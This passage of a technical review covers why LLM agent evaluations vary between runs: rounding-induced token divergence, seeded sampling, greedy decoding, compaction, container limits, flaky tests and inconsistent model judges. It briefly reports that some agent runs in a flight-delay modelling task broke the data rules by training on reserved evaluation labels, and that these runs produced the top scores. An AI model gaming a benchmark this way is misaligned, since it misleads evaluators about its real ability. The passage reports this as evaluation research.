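The model treats d as constant, though d would rise if errors accumulated as the text grew longer. Yuan and colleagues describe such accumulation. Chu and colleagues tracked the cached keys and values and found no measurable growth in the errors before the first changed token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical perturbation varied by only about 5 percent with position. Long answers therefore seem to diverge more often mainly because they contain more near ties.

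The assumption that every token carries the same risk of divergence is weaker. Of the 100 TinyLlama prompts, 33 diverged within the first 51 tokens, 15 in the next 50 and 11 later. These counts imply that the rate falls from about 0.8 percent per token to 0.5 percent and then to near 0.15 percent. The last figure is somewhat too low because some answers finished before the limit of 256 tokens. Prompts with many near ties diverge early, and those that remain have fewer. A single average rate therefore overstates how quickly the last matching pairs disappear. Even at 0.15 percent, fewer than one pair in a million would still match after 10,000 tokens.

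The FP32 row is probably too optimistic for reasoning models, given how often Yuan and colleagues saw their FP32 answers differ. The value of d can also drop to zero in some setups. With texts of 384 tokens, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 8 and 16 changed the logit gap at about 54 percent of positions, while a batch of 32 changed it at none. With 512 tokens, none of the three batch sizes had any effect, so testing only that length would have made the model look perfectly reproducible.

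### Sampling with a fixed seed

At temperatures above 0, software can draw a token by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token, with lengths equal to the tokens' probabilities. It then generates a random number in that interval and picks the token whose segment contains it. Two runs with the same seed use the same random number, but differences in rounding shift the segment boundaries slightly. If the number falls between a boundary's positions in the two runs, the runs pick different tokens.

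Whatever the sampling method, the chance that the two runs pick different tokens is at least the total variation distance between their distributions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each token. In the "know" and "have" example it is about 3.1 percent, so two sampled runs with a shared seed could agree up to 97 percent of the time, whereas greedy decoding always picked different words.

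A small perturbation can also change a sampled token where it would not change the greedy choice. If two tokens have probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, their logits are 0.85 apart, and a shift of 0.1 in that gap doesn't change which token is more likely. But if the shift widens the gap, it raises the 70 percent to 72 percent, so two runs with the same seed, one with the shift and one without, will sample different tokens at that position at least 2 percent of the time. Sampling therefore extends the risk from near ties, where it is concentrated under greedy decoding, to every position where the model is unsure.

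Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured these shifts in probability in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters in BF16 on four types of GPU, batching each test question with randomly chosen others and repeating this 50 times. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, but those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the difference comes from the softmax function. With two candidates, a small change in the logit gap changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much, which is a quarter of the change when p is 0.5 but only about a hundredth when p is 0.99.

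The shifts were similar in size across all four models, all four GPU types, and versions of Gemma 3 ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues infer that models differ in stability mainly because their confidence and output length differ. If so, an evaluator could estimate a model's stability from the token probabilities in a single run.

The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found larger variations in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found the opposite, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no change between batches of 2 and 64. The three studies compared different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they don't establish a general rule about which batch size is safest.

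*DiFR* explains that most modern inference engines sample with the Gumbel-Max method, which adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. A shared seed fixes those random numbers, so two runs can disagree only where the totals are nearly tied. In the paper's tests at temperature 1, with a shared seed and identical preceding text, different GPUs and software picked the same token about 99 percent of the time for two 8-billion-parameter models, and 95 to almost 100 percent of the time for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. With a different seed, agreement fell to between 76 and 85 percent.

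At a disagreement rate of 1 percent per token, half of all pairs will have diverged after about 70 tokens. With different seeds, half will have diverged after only three to five tokens. A shared seed therefore delays divergence considerably, but it can't keep two agent runs identical for thousands of tokens unless the logits also match.

Reusing a seed can also make a result look more certain than it is. Yuan and colleagues sampled answers to each AIME'24 problem at temperature 0.7, in six combinations of batch size and GPU count. With 16 attempts per problem in FP32, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored exactly 11.46 percent in all six. This agreement would be very unlikely unless the setups had reused the same random draws. In BF16, where rounding altered the draws, the scores ranged from 9.38 to 11.25 percent. Repeating the same draws adds no information about the model's ability, so the six identical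 FP32 scores are no more accurate an estimate than one of them alone. With 64 attempts per problem, the FP32 score was 11.25 percent.

Yuan and colleagues argue that researchers who sample in BF16 may need substantially more attempts than those who use higher-precision formats. Their MATH500 results partly support this, since scores varied most in BF16 for all four models. The AIME'24 results are less clear. With 64 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's scores had a standard deviation of 0.74 points in FP32 and 0.37 in BF16, but with only six scores in each group, ordinary sampling noise could easily produce that difference.

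### Inside the network

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) report in *Numerical Instability and Chaos* that a tiny perturbation within the network either disappears or suddenly grows. They made very small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt at the model's input and measured the effect on the final hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, mostly in FP32.

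The outcome depended on the size of the change. In the stable regime, the change is so small that rounding removes it, and the output stays bit-identical. In the chaotic regime, the change is just large enough to alter some rounded values, and the resulting errors grow through the layers until they outweigh the model's real response to the input. In the signal-dominated regime, the change is large enough that the real response outweighs the rounding errors.

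For one prompt, the largest change that left the hidden state untouched averaged about 0.00000000009 across 4,096 directions. It varied little between directions, even though the model's theoretical sensitivity ranged from almost zero to more than 600. Rounding therefore largely determined the threshold. Repeating part of the analysis in BF16 and in a 64-bit format moved the boundaries between the regimes but did not remove them.

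Islam and colleagues increased a numerical perturbation in tiny steps. Most steps had no effect on the hidden state, but a few made it jump. They measured instability by dividing the change in the hidden state by the size of the step. The median was zero, but the mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million. The means are this large because the steps were extremely small; the hidden state itself moved by at most 0.015.

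Jumps of that size can change the top token only when the two best tokens are nearly tied. Islam and colleagues created a near-tie by adjusting the input for the prompt "The capital of France is" until the two best tokens had almost equal logits. They then varied the input by up to 0.00000001 in two directions and mapped which token ranked highest. The map had roughly 800 separate regions, and about 16 percent of neighbouring points had different top tokens. This close to a tie, there is no practical way to predict which token will rank highest.

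This near tie was artificial. For prompts that had not been adjusted to create a tie, the gap between the two highest logits averaged between 0.5 and 1.0 and barely moved, so jumps like these would rarely have changed the token. The experiments also cover only two models, with 100 prompts per dataset for Llama and 10 for gpt-oss-20b. Islam and colleagues suggest that numerical instability causes many failures in systems of cooperating agents, but they ran no agents.

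They describe the growth of errors as chaos, but they measured it across the layers of a single forward pass, whereas Lyapunov exponents, the usual measure of chaos, describe growth over time. Chu and colleagues found no such growth from one token to the next until a token changed. At that position, the difference between the two runs' cached values jumped to between 12 and 82 times its earlier level, depending on the model, and the runs continued different texts from then on.

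## How a changed token changes the agent's actions and score

Django, a Python web framework, includes a class called Paginator that splits a long list into pages. One SWE-Bench-Verified task asks the agent to change this class so that programmers can loop over the pages directly. Bjarnason and colleagues compare two runs of Qwen3-32B on this task, both with greedy decoding and the same scaffold.

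In the first 93 tokens, which are identical in both runs, the model restates the request and concludes that it has to find the class. The first run then continues with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model guesses the file's location correctly and searches only that file, while in the second it searches the whole folder. The two searches return different text, which adds to the differences between the prompts. In the first run, the model eventually inserts the new code in the wrong place, breaks the file's syntax and fails. In the second, it studies the code more closely, finds the right place and succeeds.

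The runs separated before either had called a tool, so a slow network or a changed file can't explain the split. Rounding on the server probably caused it. It is less certain that the choice of phrase caused the failure, because the first run had already found the right file when it made the mistake that led it to fail. Another run with the same opening might have avoided that mistake. Testing this would require restarting many runs from the 94th token with each phrase and comparing how often they succeed. *Before the First Edit?* (2026), which examines guidance for coding agents, sets a similar standard for claims about individual trajectories.

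### Sixty thousand trajectories

The Django example comes from a study by Bjarnason and colleagues, who tested three open models. These were Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding agents; and Devstral-2, a coding model with 123 billion parameters. They ran each model in two scaffolds, a minimal one they wrote called nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used in training. In each scaffold, they used both the model's recommended temperature and temperature 0. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs.

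The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the ten passes in brackets.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
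| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The best and worst of the ten passes in each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. This is roughly consistent with the standard deviations, since ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations. More passes would widen the range, so the standard deviation is better for comparing studies. The paper's abstract mentions standard deviations above 1.5 points even at temperature 0. In the table, three of the six configurations at that temperature exceed 1.5 points, and the other three are between 1.0 and 1.5.

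Greedy decoding delayed the first divergence only slightly. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, it came at a median of token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B in the same scaffold, the median moved from token 9 to token 32. Almost all of a run's tool calls come after token 56, so they follow the typical first divergence even with greedy decoding.

The scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperatures. The standard deviation stayed the same in two of the six rows and rose in the other four. The increases could be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten passes has an uncertainty of about 25%. The pooled standard deviation across the six rows is 1.2 points at the recommended temperatures and 1.5 at temperature 0, a difference that is also too small to show that greedy decoding makes scores less stable.

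### Why greedy decoding does not narrow the spread

It seems natural to expect a rare rounding error to cause less variation than a random draw at every token. Simple probability shows why it may not. Suppose an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, and all runs are independent. For a benchmark of N tasks,

variance of the score = (1/N²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance. A task adds nothing to the variance if the agent always or never solves it, and adds the most if the agent has a 50 percent chance of solving it. If all 500 tasks had a 50 percent chance of success, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points, the largest value possible under these assumptions.

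The formula does not include the size of the first difference between two runs. A smaller disturbance may take longer to change a token, but the rest of the run can then develop differently. The effect on the score then depends on how uncertain the agent's success on each task is. A rounding error that changes token 56 leaves the outcome nearly as uncertain as a random draw that changes token 5.

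For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, the formula gives a standard deviation of 2.1 points if every task has the same 34.4 percent chance of success. The measured value was 1.5 points, which fits the uneven success rates seen in the model's pass@5 and pass^5. At that standard deviation, two passes should disagree on about 22 percent of the tasks.

Other studies have counted such disagreements. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested web-development agents at temperature 0, with and without a simulated user. The simulated user comments only after a first attempt has failed, so the first attempts in the two conditions were repeats of the same test. They had different results on 11.5 percent of 980 tasks for one model and 12.7 percent of 820 for another. *Before the First Edit?* ran three setups five times each on SWE-rebench, another set of software issues, and found that 13 to 14 percent of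 pairs of runs on the same task had different results.

This explanation fits the results of Bjarnason and colleagues, but they did not test it by disturbing runs by different amounts. It also depends on runs diverging early. In short tasks, greedy decoding can reduce variation by keeping runs together until they finish. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models questions answerable in about five steps with three tools. On a subset of 20 questions, with five runs each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.7 different action sequences per question at temperature 0.7, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.2. At temperature 0, both produced one. GPT-5 fell only from 1.6 to 1.4, and Llama 3.1 70B still produced 2.3.

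### Why temperature 0 measures something else

DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower with greedy decoding in nano-agent and 15 points lower in R2E-Gym. Variation between passes could not explain either drop. A test at temperature 0 therefore measures the model's performance with greedy decoding, which may differ from its performance at the temperature people use.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that switching from sampling to greedy decoding can change a model's expected score even when each answer is one word. In its example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being correct at temperature 1 is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions. Its expected score is 67 percent. With greedy decoding it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets every question right where its chance was above one half. That is three quarters of the questions,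 so the score rises to 75 percent. If the chances were instead spread evenly between 0 and two thirds, greedy decoding would lower the score from 33 to 25 percent.

In long answers, greedy decoding can also trap a model in a loop. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) studied models that search for a path and return to the starting point after a mistake. With greedy decoding, a model tends to repeat the same one or two paths because it always picks its top choice. Sampling can lead it to try another path, but doesn't remove the underlying error. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) attributes a large loss of accuracy in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to loops and length limits. The model got 61.7 percent of a set of problems right with greedy decoding and 73.3 percent at temperature 0.6.

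Bjarnason and colleagues say sampling helps DeepSWE-preview explore, but they did not establish whether loops caused its lower scores at temperature 0. Fine-tuning probably made the model sensitive to temperature, since its base model, Qwen3-32B, lost no points at temperature 0 in nano-agent and 1.6 in R2E-Gym.

The shift is large enough to reverse a ranking. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures and trailed it by 3.1 points at temperature 0. An evaluator who switched to greedy decoding to get steadier results would have concluded that fine-tuning made the model worse, and the results would have been no steadier. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature.

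### Different text, similar actions

Two runs can use different words and still do much the same thing. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured this with 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. Six models attempted each task ten times at temperature 1.

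Yagubyan compared the runs in two ways. Tool-sequence similarity takes the number of changes needed to turn one run's list of tools into another's, divides it by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. If one run searches the inbox, looks up a contact and creates a calendar event, and another skips the lookup, their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Argument consistency is the number of argument values that two tool calls share, divided by the number of distinct values across both. Two emails to the same address with different subject lines share one value, the address, out of three, so their consistency is 0.33.

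The average was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because the argument measure penalises a single change heavily and gives 0 to any step where the runs use different tools. The final messages to the user were identical less than 5 percent of the time.

Groups of runs with a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2 percent of the time, compared with 61.2 percent for the other groups. Argument consistency had no significant relationship with correctness. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless, and for these tasks it often was, as when one run looked up "Alice" and another looked up "alice". Task difficulty may explain some of the link between consistent tool choice and success, since a hard task can make an agent both less consistent and less successful.

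The conclusion would not hold for the Django runs. Both runs started by calling the same tool, a command line, and these first calls differed only in the argument specifying where to search. A coding agent may do most of its work through a command line, so comparing tool names would miss most of the differences between its runs.

Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, changed the wording of questions instead of rerunning them unchanged. Across 68 combinations of model, benchmark and scaffold, paraphrases and synonyms changed the final answer about 20 percentage points more often than reordering the text, reformatting it or adding an irrelevant sentence. This figure may not apply widely. On a held-out model, the difference averaged only about 1 point in the four combinations where they expected it. When a second model judged a sample of the answers, the difference was positive in only 20 of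 36 combinations.

The trajectories of the held-back model are more useful here. After a paraphrase or synonym change, the agent usually began with the same action, but from the second step its written reasoning drifted further from the original than after a layout change. The answers changed hardly more often than after a layout change, so much of this drift made no difference to the result. An evaluator also can't assume that two runs still match because their first actions did. The tasks were short maths and reading questions, which give an agent little opportunity to change its surroundings.

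### Rare runs that go on far too long

An average can hide a few runs that behave very differently from the rest. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered one of an agent's inputs at a time, either the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier conversation or the tool descriptions. They removed information, added irrelevant material or introduced errors. These changes are much larger than a single changed token.

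For the model Hunyuan-3-High, the edits hardly changed the length of a typical run. The median ratio of edited to original length stayed between 0.82 and 1.11, measured in tool calls, turns or tokens. But the average number of input tokens nearly doubled when the edits introduced errors or altered the earlier conversation, because a few runs went into something like a loop. Among successful runs, average token use rose by 73 percent, while the median barely changed.

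Xu and colleagues ran each version of a task only once, so some of these differences could be ordinary variation between runs, which can be large. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated coding tasks ten times each with the same prompt and code. Of the ten runs, the one that used the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the one that used the fewest. A time or token limit can turn such variation into differences in score by cutting off a run that would have succeeded.

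### Fifty-two attempts at one job

A pass/fail grade doesn't show how much the quality of the work varies. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) used a task with a continuous score. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and tries to improve it in up to 40 experiments. The final program is scored on a million flights the agent never saw. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. The original program scores 0.7148.

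In the main experiment, three agents (scaffolds) each worked with two models, and each of the six pairings attempted the task 52 times. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules. Among the rest, the pairings' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a difference of 0.0095. The standard deviation within a typical pairing was larger, at 0.0107. If two pairings with the same model were compared on three runs each, the weaker one would score higher 28 to 44 percent of the time, so reliable rankings would take many more runs.

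Very little of this variation came from the scoring. The limited number of test flights added an error of about 0.0005, and retraining a delivered program changed its score by about 0.0002. So most of the variation came from what the agents did, including any effect of changes on the hosted servers that ran the models. Some of the variation was specific to the data. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the differences between runs halved.

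Every run that kept to the rules beat the original program, one by only 0.0007. If any improvement had counted as a pass, all of these runs would have passed and the agents would have looked perfectly consistent. If the pass mark had been the median score, 0.7412, half would have passed and half would have failed. How much a benchmark score varies therefore depends partly on the pass mark the grader chooses.

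Five of the rule-breaking runs trained the program on labelled data that the rules reserved for evaluation, and the other five computed features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. These ten runs included the seven highest scores in the experiment. Removing them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but left the difference between the pairings' averages almost unchanged. The violations matter for safety evaluations because the same setup broke the rules only occasionally, so a single run would probably have missed them.

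### What damps or amplifies divergence

In Yagubyan's tests, agents acted less consistently when the instructions were vague. Argument consistency averaged 0.72 on tasks with clear instructions and 0.52 on deliberately vague ones, such as "Get me ready for the investor call." Tool-sequence similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Because the tests included only four vague tasks, the size of the effect is uncertain. A vague request can be carried out in more than one reasonable way, so a small change early on can lead to a different plan.

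The number of decisions also seems to matter. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found the most variation between runs on complicated tasks involving several applications and the least on simple tasks in a single application. Some of the low variation was repeated failure. For example, one model scored 0.10 on an expense-claim task in all three runs. Similarly, Mehta found that 61 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions where it took nearly the same steps every time.

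Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated consistent errors from inconsistent ones using the formula

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the agent's average result, and variance measures how much individual results scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues found that on software tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error where agents took more actions. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain this pattern, so the researchers also compared runs of the same task. Runs with more actions than the median again had a larger share of error from variance, even though average scores were similar. Agents may still take more actions because they are already in trouble, in which case the extra length would result from the variation rather than cause it.

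A model that takes more steps does not necessarily vary more from run to run. On 50 software tasks, Mehta found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 53 steps and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 28, but the standard deviation of the number of steps was 18 percent of the mean for Claude and 69 percent for Llama.

Error messages may help an agent recover before a mistake spreads. When Xu and colleagues gave Hunyuan-3-High a false description of a tool, its success rate fell by 21 points. Removing a tool, or adding one that didn't exist, lowered it by only 4 to 5 points. The researchers suggest that a false description does more harm because the tool still runs and produces no error. The evidence is weak because the figures amount to a net loss of four successes in 19 tasks for false descriptions and one in 19 for removed tools.

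### Compaction and runs that last for hours

Many agents, including Codex, summarize their history when it grows too long, a step called compaction. This could make two runs more similar if the summaries left out unimportant differences, or less similar if one summary omitted something the other kept. Bjarnason and colleagues left the effect of compaction on variation to future work.

Some evidence suggests that the summaries add variation of their own. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that a model given the same conversation and prompt wrote a different summary every time, and that the summaries varied more in length and content as the conversation grew. The agent works from the summary, so these differences can affect everything it does afterwards.

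Compaction can also lose information that an agent needs. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took successful runs, compacted their history partway through and had agents finish the tasks. The agents succeeded 56.7 percent of the time on average, and 68.5 percent with the best model. Compaction may not account for all the failures, because the original runs were selected for success and some of the new attempts would probably have failed even with the full history.

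Such losses don't always lower average scores. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compacting earlier or later made no measurable difference to the scores of two models with million-token context windows. Yet on one benchmark, the first summary dropped an average of about a third of the rules against cheating, and later summaries dropped more. An agent's score could therefore stay the same while its chance of breaking a rule changed.

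*EvoWeb* (2026) repeated an evaluation three times in a scaffold that manages compaction, with ten successive requests in each trajectory. The standard deviation of the overall grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.004 to about 0.025 depending on the model. Averages can therefore be fairly stable in such a scaffold, but these results do not show whether compaction made them more or less stable. Testing that would require repeating the same tasks many times with and without compaction.

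Few studies have repeated very long runs. Bjarnason and colleagues capped runs at 500 tool calls in one scaffold and 100 in the other. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka allowed up to five hours of processor time per run, but tested only one task. Bjarnason and colleagues expect variation to grow as tasks get longer, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones. Even if trajectories keep diverging over many hours, a pass/fail score will vary more only if the extra length makes success uncertain on more tasks.

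## Noise from the environment and the grader

Two agents that issue the same commands can get different results. A command may run out of memory on one server and finish on another, or download a package that has changed since the last run. The grader can also make errors. Some of these effects vary randomly between runs, but others are constant on a given setup, so repeating the evaluation there will not remove them.

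### Anthropic's resource experiment

Coding agents usually work in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and a limited share of a server's memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. Anthropic's scores had not matched the official leaderboard, and as many as 6 percent of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

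Container software has one setting for the amount of memory a container is guaranteed and another for the limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark specified for each task, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider tolerated such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time. The table shows three of these settings. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the setting had no effect.

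| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Errors fell sharply up to three times the specification, but the score hardly changed because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from crashing had succeeded, those runs would explain less than half of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

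A p-value of 0.40 does not prove that the smaller change had no effect. Anthropic advises scepticism about any leaderboard gap below 3 points unless the two setups are documented and matched.

Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each. The score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. This is weaker evidence than the Terminal-Bench result because, if each setting had 2,270 runs, the standard deviation of the difference from chance alone could be as high as 1.5 points. But the score rose steadily with memory, and a smaller effect makes sense because these tasks need fewer resources.

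### When a limit changes the test

A memory limit causes random noise when a run uses about as much memory as the limit allows, because a momentary spike may or may not kill the container. A tight limit can also rule out some solutions on every run. One Terminal-Bench task is to fit a Bayesian network. Some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A tight limit therefore tests whether an agent chooses a method that uses little memory, as well as whether it can solve the problem. Tight and generous limits both make reasonable tests, but scores from one are not comparable with scores from the other.

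Time limits have a similar effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of all failed runs on a corrected version of Terminal-Bench had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a simpler scaffold, but most of that gap disappeared when runs had up to 32 times as long, so it had mainly reflected speed. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) lifted the memory and time limits together, which raised scores by roughly 5 to 10 percent across models.

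Time spent waiting for the model's server or for a download usually counts toward the agent's time limit. If many runs share a server or a network connection, each may complete fewer steps before the limit. Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day and suspects that the model's servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but has not measured the effect.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs that crash. Gupta and colleagues count every infrastructure failure as a failed attempt. Buchanan and colleagues exclude infrastructure errors other than timeouts, about 27 percent of the original runs, from their analysis of why agents fail. In a safety evaluation, if a container crashes before the agent could misbehave, counting the run as harmless makes the rate of misbehavior look lower than it is.

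### Changing packages and websites

A task can also break after its release. In AssistantBench, a set of web tasks, one agent looking for a restaurant got an error from its first search engine and a CAPTCHA from its second. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, attribute 5 of the 23 AssistantBench failures they examined to broken tasks like this one.

The developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had fixed the software in each container, but the tasks could still reach the internet. Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 tasks. They used AI agents to collect user reports and past trajectories, look for defects and draft repairs. A program reran each task's reference solution, and human maintainers decided which repairs to accept. They found defects in 28 tasks, some with more than one kind:

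- In 16 tasks, the tests did not match the instructions. One task's tests required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, which the instructions did not mention.
- In 12 tasks, an outside package, service or website had changed.
- In 8 tasks, the environment was at fault, usually because it allowed too little memory or time.

When 19 agents ran on both the old and repaired versions of the benchmark, each agent's score changed by up to 12 points. The rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order), although some agents moved by as many as three places. On one task, changing only the tests raised the average pass rate from 5 to 80 percent. On another, the pass rate fell from 53 to 37 percent because the old grader had been accepting wrong answers. A broken build had left it with no correct answer to compare against.

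Terminal-Bench (2026) released the repaired tasks in May as version 2.1. For version 4.0, in August 2026, Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's calibration method of running the tasks with far more resources than they should need and then choosing a limit that doesn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely reach. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, two of them because every recent model solved them in all five attempts.

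The version number now shows which old results are still usable. If the first digit changes, evaluators must rerun the agents because the tasks or resources have changed. If the second changes, they only need to regrade existing runs. If the third changes, the old scores are still valid.

### Simulated users

The simulated customer in τ-bench and its successors is also part of the environment. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and tried seven models as the customer on 375 tasks. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent. Each agent-customer pair attempted each task only once, but chance is unlikely to explain a range this wide, because it would give each average a standard deviation of at most 2.7 points. Repeating the test with only one simulated customer would not reveal this difference.

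The customers often gave information before the agent asked for it, against their instructions. This hardly changed the agent's success rate, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call on average as a result. The score therefore did not show that the agent had faced an easier conversation.

Errors that make a task impossible seem to be much rarer. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators found them in only 4 of 194 conversations.

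### Flaky tests and wrong verdicts

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured how often this affects grading by rerunning the tests from 1,929 archived evaluations of code changes written by agents. They tested each change three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one, to imitate a crowded server. With four processors, only two of the 1,929 gave inconsistent verdicts. Those two, both from the same task, were also the only ones whose majority verdict changed with less processing power. Flaky tests therefore added very little noise here, though the sample came from one benchmark and could miss rare problems.

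A grader can also be consistently wrong. Dong and colleagues examined 150 runs that five benchmarks for web and desktop agents had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people checked all the cases where the models disagreed and some where they agreed. In 10.7 percent of the runs, the agent had completed the task but the grader had rejected the result. Another 4.7 percent involved broken tasks, such as a request to display the battery level on a virtual machine that has no battery.

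At that rate, an agent with a recorded score of 40 percent would really have solved about 46 percent of its tasks. This is only an illustration, because the error rate varied across benchmarks and the audit did not check for failures that graders had marked as successes.

Other audits have found similar problems. Reviewers for *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, found that 9 of 168 runs had been incorrectly marked as failures. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software issues, are broken.

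### Judges that change their minds

When no program can check the answer, evaluators often use a language model as the judge. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. A 95 percent chance of matching the majority of all 50 required 11 votes on average. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

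The answers were deliberately close in quality, so judges may be more consistent when one is clearly better. The order of the two answers also changed at random between trials, so some of the inconsistency may reflect a preference for a position rather than random variation. One judge, for example, favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions.

Larger models can be inconsistent too. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested several judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and the most consistent one gave the same verdict three times in a row in only 61.3 percent of cases.

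A model judge can be consistent and still inaccurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested models that grade essays, and most gave reliable scores after a single reading. But each had its own bias toward harshness or leniency, which lowering the temperature hardly changed. The paper concludes that repeating the grading makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

### Telling noise from bias

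We can write the score from one evaluation pass as

score = T + B + E

T is the expected score under the conditions the evaluator cares about, B is the bias of the particular setup, which is the same in every pass, and E is random noise with a mean of zero. Averaging n independent passes divides the standard deviation of E by √n but leaves B unchanged. If a tight memory limit lowers the score by 6 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, averaging 25 passes reduces that standard deviation to 0.3 points, but the average is still about 6 points too low.

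To tell the two apart, an evaluator can first repeat the test within one setup and then repeat it in others.

Repeating runs within one setup measures E, which can be very large on a single task. *SaaS-Bench* gives partial credit for each correct step in an office task. In three attempts at handling an employee's grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10. The software returned to the same starting state before every run, so the paper rules out the environment as the cause and attributes the variation to random sampling and early decisions that are hard to undo. The reset rules out leftover data from earlier runs, but the pages or the model's server could still have varied in speed.

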